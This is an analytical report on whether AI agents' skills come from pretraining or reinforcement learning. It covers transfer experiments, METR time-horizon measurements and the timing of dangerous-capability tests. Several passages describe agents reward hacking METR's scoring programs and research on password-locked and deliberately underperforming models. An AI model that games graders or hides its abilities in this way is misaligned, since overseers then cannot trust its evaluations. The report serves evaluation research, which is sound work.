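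Besides supplying transcripts, a model can help prepare its successors' training data. *IQuest-Q1* describes a model that made 35 errors in a single long task because it used the wrong tool names and parameters. An agent built on the same model examined 6,054 tool calls and found that the training data favoured one format for calling tools and that some records did not match their own tool definitions. The agent cleaned the data, added other formats and prepared a training run of 2.35 billion tokens. Human experts reviewed its diagnosis before approving the run.

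### Agent transcripts in ordinary web text

If web text already contained many agent transcripts, even a model with no mid-training could have learned from earlier agents. There is little direct evidence that web text contains many. Singhal and colleagues say that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions and cite NVIDIA's own Nemotron corpus as an example. They give no count, and other companies' corpora may differ.

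This may not last, because developers have begun to publish transcripts. The small SFT set in *daVinci-Dev* was a public collection, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the project plans to release a substantial part of its own data. Developers gathering text for pretraining could collect such files by accident.

Agents' work may also enter the training data through pull requests. *daVinci-Dev* excluded those created by bots, but an agent's patch is hard to recognise when a person submits it under their own name. *SWE-Universe* collected pull requests from 2021 to 2025, a period in which programmers began to use coding agents. A finished patch leaves out the commands, failed tests and corrections that produced it, so a model trained on such patches could learn how agents write code but would see little of how they work through a task.

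## Transfer from one kind of task to another

A model can learn a skill from another model's transcripts, so its improvement on training tasks often doesn't show where the skill came from. Its results on other tasks provide separate evidence. If an RL environment creates a skill, the gain should be large in that environment and small elsewhere, whereas if RL brings out a general competence from pretraining, training on one kind of task should help with many others.

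Narrow transfer is weaker evidence than broad transfer because it fits both views. An agent always has to learn an environment's commands and the format of its replies, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to other environments even if its other skills came from pretraining. For example, Singhal and colleagues collected transcripts from many harnesses because those from a single harness transfer poorly to others.

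Wide transfer may also occur because practice in varied environments teaches habits that help with almost any task, such as checking work and recovering from errors. These habits would come from the environments, but a reader could not distinguish them from general competence by looking at a table of scores.

### Single-step code repair and agent work

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to repair code without working as an agent. Software around the model splits the job into fixed steps. The model reads a bug report and names the files to change, then reads those files and writes the whole repair in one reply. It cannot run commands or react to failed tests.

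The team mid-trained the base model Qwen2.5-72B on about 150 billion tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written, followed by RL on writing repairs and tests.

They tested how much of this carries over to agent work using four versions of the model: the base model and the versions after mid-training, SFT and RL. They trained each version to imitate up to 5,016 agent transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran it as an agent on SWE-bench Verified. The RL version needed about 100 transcripts to match the base model's best score, while the base model needed the full set, with 48 times as many tokens. With the full set, the RL version solved 48.6% of the tasks in one attempt.

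Most of this head start came from mid-training. The RL version did best in nearly every comparison, but with 200 or more transcripts the mid-trained version did about as well. With no transcripts at all, the SFT version beat the RL version, perhaps because RL had tied the model more closely to the single-step format.

Besides single-step repair, the mid-training data included 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent interactions. The team used this material four times, so it made up more than half of the 150 billion tokens. The experiment therefore can't show that single-step practice alone prepares a model for agent work.

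The experiment gives some idea of what carried over. The team checked whether each agent's first repair, made before it had rerun any tests, was already correct. Over three runs on 500 tasks, the version that came straight from the base model had 484 correct first repairs and the RL version had 605. Later checking and revision added 94 successes for the base version and 113 for the RL version. Of the RL version's 140 extra successes, 121 therefore came from better first repairs and 19 from later checking and revision.

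This looks similar to the string-function experiments, where a model used skills it already had in a new procedure. General habits contributed less. The RL version kept solving more tasks when it had more than 70 turns, while the base version gained little beyond about 50.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the effect of single-step RL on its own. They used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter model to write repairs in one reply. Most of the tasks came without a working sandbox, so another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the repairs. The RL ran for 40 to 50 training steps.

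| SWE-bench Verified | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step repair, average of four attempts | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Agent in OpenHands, average of four attempts | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| Agent in OpenHands, pass@4 | 64.2% | 65.0% |

The NVIDIA researchers take this one-point gain as evidence that better code repair generalises to agent work. But the gain is 20 extra successes in 2,000 attempts, and Singhal and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark vary by about a point between runs. The model had also been through supervised fine-tuning on 125,000 agent samples and 389,000 single-step ones, so it may already have learned most of what more single-step practice could teach it.

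The finished model is better evidence on how far coding skill transfers. It scored 87.2 on LiveCodeBench against 74.6 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. But it was far behind the Qwen model as an agent, scoring 21.1 against 40.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 50.2 against 69.2 on SWE-bench Verified. So skill at self-contained programming problems doesn't by itself make a strong agent. The NVIDIA researchers name both more knowledge-intensive pretraining and more agentic RL as remedies, which doesn't settle whether agent skills come from pretraining or RL.

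### Training in one environment and testing in others

A more direct test is to run RL in a single environment and measure the model in environments it has never seen. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with five text environments: a simulated online shop (WebShop), questions with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), the household simulation ALFWorld and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO. Neither was a base model, because both had already been instruction-tuned. The table shows changes in the 7B model's score, in points:

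| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. The 3B model gained about 51 and 3.3.

Gains from RL did transfer to harder tasks within the same environment. When the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. So RL had taught it general skills for using the shop, such as how to search it and read its pages.

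Gains outside the training environment depended heavily on which environment was tested. Across both model sizes, scores rose in all 16 comparisons on TextCraft and BabyAI, but in only six of 16 on ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues point out that TextCraft and BabyAI need little background knowledge. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent no hint about what to change.

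The largest gain outside the training environment came from a search habit useful in both SearchQA and WebShop. Before RL, the 7B model tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box. After RL on SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1.

A habit learned in one environment can also hurt performance in another. After training on BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every turn, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's growing dependence on the list. That explanation is incomplete, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

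The researchers found little sign that RL had taught the models to check their work. GPT-5-mini sorted the failed attempts by cause and attributed more than 10% in every environment to what the researchers call confirmation bias, in which the agent trusts its first conclusion and skips further checks. They did not report this breakdown for the models before RL, so it is unclear whether training made the problem more or less common.

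Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found worse transfer with a similar design. The team, mostly at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or the laboratory simulation ScienceWorld, and repeated every run with three random seeds. RL raised the score in the training environment by 20 to 61 points. In other environments, the score fell in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the average change was a loss of about six points.

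Both studies use WebShop and ALFWorld, but their models had different prior training. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so Liu and colleagues first gave it 20 steps of RL there, which raised its score to 34.4%. Further RL in ALFWorld or Sokoban then cut the score to about 15%. The models that Xi and colleagues used had no such recent training to lose. The WebShop skill was probably a fragile way of using the shop's interface, since 20 steps could bring it out and 150 steps elsewhere could remove more than half of it.

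Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the text the agent read during training. The score still stayed below its starting level in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also found that training on Sokoban and ScienceWorld, whose tasks need long plans, lowered scores less than training on ALFWorld. They call this finding indicative rather than conclusive because they studied only four environments.

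### Practice in many environments

RL in a single environment rewards only the skills useful there, so these studies may understate what varied practice can teach. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments in stages from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Web-search tasks improved most, from 7% to 47%. Most of the gain came from the first 500 environments.

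Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, built tasks that require several services, such as booking a restaurant that fits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. They trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on 800 example transcripts and then with RL on 2,154 tasks. The RL tasks first linked two services in one line of business, then three or more, then services from different lines of business, and finally required the agent to deal with a user too. Together, SFT and RL raised the model's scores on three outside benchmarks from 1.7 to 10.8 for constrained shopping plans, from 7.0 to 14.0 for coordinated services and from 14.4 to 23.6 for general assistant work.

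They also tested a model of the same size trained with their own reproduction of the Agent-World method. Its scores rose on the same three benchmarks but fell from 11.5 to 9.3 on a fourth, τ²-bench, which tests customer service with tools and a simulated user. Wider practice therefore doesn't help on every tool-calling task.

Adding training environments can even make a model worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports this for agents that work from images. With 256 training samples per environment, their success rate in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Their success rate in the training environments also fell, from a peak of 66.3% to 42.1%, which suggests interference between environments rather than overfitting.

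*Gym-V* (2026), which also uses visual tasks, found that training on broad categories of single-turn problems helped with other categories, while narrow training could hurt. Transfer between its multi-turn games was weaker. Training on the grid game FrozenLake, for example, lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048.

*LatentGym* (2026) gives the clearest support for the idea that agents learn general habits, in a setting designed to teach one. An agent faces a series of related tasks with a hidden common structure, and it does better if it uses what it learned on the earlier ones. The paper trained agents on three environments and tested them on a fourth. Averaged over the four possible test environments, total reward was 14% higher than the starting model's, and the largest gains were about 20%, in Hangman and a number-guessing game. Some of the agents' improvement from the first task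 to the last also carried over to the test environment, although the training reward did not target it.

### Coding and computer use

Computer use, in which an agent works with ordinary programs by looking at the screen and moving the cursor, is a larger test of the two accounts. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024) reports surprisingly broad transfer. After training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could carry out written requests in other software, and it retried steps when it met an obstacle.

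Anthropic's post on computer use fits the elicitation account well. In it, Anthropic credits its earlier work on images and tool use, and describes computer use as mainly a way for models to apply their existing cognitive skills. The one new skill it stresses is counting pixels accurately enough to place the cursor. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the training was RL, so the post is weak evidence about environments.

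The transfer was broad but unreliable. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the model scored 14.9%, while the next-best model scored 7.7% and people scored 70% to 75%. These scores are two years old and do not describe current models.

Patel still considered progress on computer use slow in June 2026. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a task has to be easy to check and also "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt it in parallel from identical starting points. A coding task is grindable because a developer can copy the project and its sandbox as often as needed. A thousand agents cannot practise the same purchase on Amazon, since the company would detect and block them.

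Patel predicts rapid progress on computer use once AI systems can write faithful replicas of websites themselves. He sees no such solution for starting a business or winning an election, where the result may take months or years and nobody can replay the attempt. An agent would need to learn the skills for those tasks elsewhere, and he thinks it is an open question how far RL on replayable tasks will generalise.

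Patel suspects that there are limits to how well training generalises, even from short tasks to long ones. His evidence is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse when they work with longer contexts than they trained on. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

Patel also mentions a rival explanation, that pretraining has too little good visual data. Coding has the advantage in both replay and pretraining data, so we can't tell from its lead over computer use which one matters more.

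Two results from Liu and colleagues suggest that easy replay is not enough for RL to work. The ScienceWorld simulator can be replayed freely, yet the Llama model's success rate stayed near zero even after extensive RL. After SFT that included expert demonstrations, it reached 18%, and RL then added 20 points. In Sokoban, RL brought no meaningful gain when the model saw the puzzle as a matrix, but it added 36 points when the model saw a list of wall and box coordinates. The puzzle was equally easy to replay in both formats. Both results involve a small text model, so they show that a model without the necessary groundwork can fail to improve with RL, but not that this explains the lag in computer use.

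One way to separate the explanations is to give an agent the same web tasks as screenshots and as text lists of each page's buttons and fields. The websites are equally hard to replay in either form, so if that is the obstacle, the agent should do badly in both. If the obstacle is a shortage of screen data, the agent should do much better with text.

A training experiment would be more conclusive. Researchers could mid-train one of two copies of a base model on recordings of people using software. They could then train each copy by RL, once on a few replica applications and once on many, and test the results on real applications that appeared in neither stage. If Patel is right, using more replicas should help both copies a great deal. If the main obstacle is the shortage of screen data, more replicas should do little for the copy trained without the recordings.

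A sudden rise in public computer-use scores would be harder to interpret, because by the time replicas become cheap, developers will probably also have added more screen data to pretraining.

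## Frontier models since 2024

Companies that train the strongest models publish far less about their training than the researchers behind the experiments above, but they release the models, so outsiders can test them. The best-known tests, by the nonprofit METR, show that agents can complete increasingly long tasks, and that task length has grown faster since developers began scaling up RL in 2024. Other parts of training changed in the same years, so RL is an obvious explanation for the faster growth but not the only possible one.

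### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

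METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them all. METR chooses a harness for each new model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Finally it fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

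P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8. Extending that curve to 99% gives about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

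The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
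| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent readings by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from a newer set of tasks, which METR described in November 2026.

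METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours on the 1.1 tasks are unreliable. Only 31 of those tasks are estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of more than three doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses.

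Another source of error is cheating, where an agent passes the scoring program without doing the task. METR calls this a reward hack. It searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. A missed cheat counts as a success and lengthens the measured horizon, most of all near the top of the range, where there are few tasks. RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, so models with more RL may well cheat more, and the newest readings would then depend most on this review.

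In the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The figure for GPT-6 Astra became public through press reports. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for that figure and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

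METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

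How fast time horizons grow also depends on how long they already are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was near the start of the flat range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the end of it. Some of the growth before 2025 therefore took little extra ability, which makes the growth since then more impressive.

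### Reliability and new tasks in the same number

A longer horizon can come from sharpening or expansion. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If further training made the model succeed every time on the tasks with mixed results and changed nothing else, its success rate at this length would rise from about a half to two-thirds. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would increase the horizon by a factor of 2.3, from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Reaching a 40-hour week requires a factor of 17, so this improvement would account for little more than one of the four doublings. Models must also have begun to complete tasks of a kind that GPT-5 failed every time.

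That is weaker evidence for expansion than it sounds, because METR makes only six attempts per task. A model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six about 53% of the time. Sampling each task as many times as Yue and colleagues did for maths would show how many of the tasks GPT-5 failed are ones it can sometimes solve.

### What developers say about training

The clearest public figures on RL compute concern OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to *How well does RL scale?*, OpenAI's launch chart for o3 shows RL compute rising a thousandfold during o1's training and another tenfold for o3. On METR's first set of tasks, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes and o3 had one of 92, an increase of about 2.4-fold for ten times the RL compute. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not shown that o1 and o3 were built on the same pretrained model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*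 also notes that METR slightly modified its usual harness for o1.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scaled up pretraining without reasoning training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, later estimated that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still had the longest time horizon METR had published when it came out, so longer horizons did not require more total training compute. OpenAI evidently found it worthwhile to spend a larger share of its compute after pretraining. The comparison can't show how far pretraining alone would have got, because METR's published readings don't include GPT-4.5. Better pretraining data may also have contributed to GPT-5's horizon.

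In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) treated 2025 as a test of RL scaling. He had thought that greatly scaling up RL might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. The horizon's doubling time did shorten, from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but he saw no very large jumps despite the increase in RL. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after that August, if the central estimate of its horizon is right.

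Pairs of models that share pretraining, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, are better evidence, but few developers identify them. According to DeepSeek's January 2025 report, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 39.2% for V3. The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, at 49.2% against 42.0%. DeepSeek explained that it had done little RL on software engineering because those tasks take so long to score. The larger gain in mathematics, where R1 had more RL, fits the environments view, but the elicitation account also predicts that RL on mathematics would bring out mathematical skill more than software repair. The closest equivalent for coding agents is Cursor's Composer 1 and 1.5, which differ mainly in a 20-fold increase in RL.

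Open developers give more detail about their environments, but they count different things. NVIDIA reports 21 verifiers (programs that score attempts) and about 1.2 million rollouts for Nemotron 3 Super. DeepSeek describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 instructions for the agent training of DeepSeek-V3.2. *SWE-Universe* counts each pull request as an environment, which brings its total to over 800,000. At eight rollouts per task, Nemotron's 1.2 million rollouts would cover only 150,000 of these. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how much RL a model received.

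Building good environments still takes human work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 29% of the tasks in which its researchers asked them to build training and evaluation environments, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of a company post.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that pretraining has kept improving too. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Astra the first "Stargate" model, after OpenAI's data-centre project, which suggests a new and larger pretraining run. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and proposed using this measure to pace development. If other developers published the same measure, outsiders could at least check whether jumps in time horizon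 coincide with jumps in pretraining.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argues from OpenAI's charts that extra RL compute improves models only a little. He compares it with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers, mostly to write out longer reasoning. He finds that developers typically need 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

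In the o1 chart, 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. In the o3 chart, 10,000 times as much raised it from about 26% to 88%. A model would therefore need roughly 10,000 times as much RL compute to go from 20% to 80%.

Ord says the increases so far were possible because RL started from a very low base. If a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110. The next two tenfold increases raise it to 200 and then 1,100. Ord concludes that most future gains from RL will have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive.

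The slope in Ord's charts may not be fixed. The charts describe one company's methods at one time, and developers have strong incentives to find methods that need less compute. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, a tenfold increase in RL brought a larger gain when the model had more pretraining. A developer that also improves pretraining may therefore get more from each unit of RL than Ord's charts imply.

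A percentage score can also make a gain look smaller than it would be on long tasks. Going from 26% to 88% multiplies the odds of success by about 21, so each tenfold increase in RL compute roughly doubled the odds. If RL had the same effect on the odds of success on METR's tasks, each tenfold increase would multiply the time horizon by about 2.5, based on GPT-5's curve. That is close to the 2.4-fold increase from o1 to o3, but the match could be a coincidence because it involves only one pair of models.

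On Ord's figures, extending the time horizon from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes to 40 hours would take about 400 times as much RL compute in 13 months. The estimate is rough, since it applies a result from mathematics to software and compares readings from two different sets of tasks. Such a large increase would be feasible only if RL was still a very small part of GPT-5's training. Otherwise, much of the growth since GPT-5 must come from better RL methods and tasks, better pretraining or longer reasoning. The figures therefore make it hard to credit the growth in horizons to the quantity of RL alone.

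Events since then fit Ord's account of RL compute better than his expectation about where gains would come from. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how fast its models improve. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the central finding that Anthropic's own index of capabilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. If METR is right, developers have been getting more capability from each unit of compute, which Ord's charts do not allow for.

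The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR says it may overstate the improvement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from RL. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and author Ramez Naam, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

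### Four things besides RL that changed

The harness's effect is the easiest of these to bound. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR changed its tasks and evaluation software, then measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, a factor of 1.6, although the model was the same. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only a tenth from the 4 hours 50 minutes reported in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

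The critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that tools such as code interpreters and harnesses account for much of the recent progress. A 1.6-fold change from the harness is larger than the gap between o3 and GPT-5 on METR's first set of tasks, so the harness could easily explain the difference between two successive releases. But a change of that size is much too small to explain the 60-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, unless harness improvements help newer models far more than older ones.

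Inference spending has also risen, and METR does not hold it constant when measuring horizons. METR limits the number of tokens in each run but checks that the limit was high enough, so a model that can make good use of more tokens gets them. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this ability comes partly from RL. Longer reasoning therefore weakens the claim that RL compute alone produces autonomy, but it does much less to weaken the claim that RL training contributes to it.

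OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. By then, over two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Most of the increase may come from more tasks rather than more computation on each, so it is not evidence about inference per task.

Changes in pretraining are the biggest problem for the inference that RL caused longer time horizons. Each new generation may use a new pretrained model or new mid-training. OpenAI's researchers credit new ideas in both pretraining and post-training for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so comparing GPT-5 with Astra means comparing two whole training recipes. METR could separate the effects of RL and pretraining by measuring one pretrained model after several different amounts of RL, but it would need a developer's cooperation.

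The tests also resemble the training tasks. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that every METR task can be scored automatically, which leaves out open-ended work and value judgments. Tasks in RL environments can also be scored automatically, so METR's tasks are a fair test of whether RL helps on that kind of task but a poor test of how far the skill extends beyond it.

Results are weaker on tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. No simple program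 can score that task, so the improvement is a small sign that competence is spreading beyond what RL trains directly, or that pretraining has improved.

Data from work inside the AI companies come from larger samples. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon on this work is thus a little under three hours, about a thirteenth of the one-work-week horizon that METR's tests suggest for Astra. Naam finds 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores.

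Part of this gap is unrelated to training, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it may work up to ten times faster. This difference could explain most of the 13-fold gap at 50% success, but not the gap at 80%. If these figures are right, the length of task that agents can complete drops more at 80% success than at 50% when they leave the benchmark, as one would expect if RL had made them reliable mainly on tasks like those they trained on. The evidence is rough, because Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations and OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved.

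## When to test for dangerous capabilities

Developers test their models for skills that could cause great harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. They can run these tests right after pretraining, at intervals during RL, or on the finished model before release. The best time depends partly on where the skill comes from.

### What each account implies for the schedule

If the elicitation account is right, a developer can learn most of what it needs to know about dangerous capabilities by testing the base model. It would lightly train a copy on relevant transcripts, give it a good harness and let it make many attempts. The developer would see any worrying score before the main RL run, while it could still tighten security. The base weights would need nearly as much protection as the finished model, because anyone who downloaded them could repeat the light training.

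If environments create the skill, a low score from the base model doesn't show that the model will still lack the skill after RL. The developer would have to test checkpoints (saved copies of the model) throughout RL and choose tests based on the environments it uses. For example, it would need to repeat its hacking tests after adding environments about software flaws, but might not need to after adding ones about spreadsheets. Releasing base weights would be less dangerous than if the skill came from pretraining, since the recipient would still need environments and the compute to use them.

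The list of environments a model trains in is an imperfect guide to what it learns. Composer, for example, learned to decompile Java bytecode on tasks meant to teach it to rebuild missing features. The list also changes quickly. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them.

If RL combines skills learned in pretraining, developers need to test both before and during RL. They could test the base model for the separate skills an attack requires, such as finding a flaw or writing code to exploit it, and test for the whole attack once RL starts to reward long chains of steps.

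A high score on an early test shows that a skill is within easy reach, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the skill is out of reach. Sun and colleagues' model solved none of its new puzzles before RL and nearly all of them afterwards. This improvement required partial credit during training, which is also possible for attacks on computer networks because they divide naturally into steps that a program can score.

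Company policies only partly follow either schedule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that early policies typically scheduled tests during training and before and after deployment. Anthropic now also commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The time horizon of Anthropic's models more than doubled in the three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a report can be out of date by the time the next one appears.

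### Recovering hidden skills with light training

An early test can miss a dangerous capability if its elicitation is weak. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied elicitation using models whose skills the researchers had deliberately hidden. They used SFT to make a model answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and like a weak one otherwise. Their usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. They put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples, so the model had to learn to recognize the right one.

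The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and it sometimes unlocked other skills that had a different password. RL with only a score for each answer also worked in many cases, but the researchers warned that elicitation may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations. That is a serious limitation for skills in which the model is better than any available expert.

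Later work used stronger locks. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), prompting recovered hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them on a programming task with the strongest lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team made some models underperform deliberately, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had a hidden skill.

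In these experiments, the models had the skills at full strength before the researchers suppressed them, whereas a base model may have only pieces of the skill needed for a long task. The closest evidence for agents is *daVinci-Dev*, in which SFT on 18,500 transcripts was enough to turn a base model into a capable agent. A developer could run the same kind of test with transcripts of hacking instead of bug repair. Quicker checks on base models are less promising, since the ones NVIDIA tried predicted scores after SFT poorly.

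The light training might teach the model a new skill instead of eliciting one it already has. For a safety test, this distinction matters less than the cost of the training. If a thief could give a stolen base model a dangerous skill with a cheap training run, the weights need protection wherever the skill came from.

### Pretraining loss as a warning

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, bases a safety proposal on a version of the elicitation account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

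The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that pretraining loss (the log of perplexity) on OpenAI's main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. With natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, and it reaches 45% at a loss of 0.8.

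A developer could use those numbers to decide when to test, but not what to test for. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

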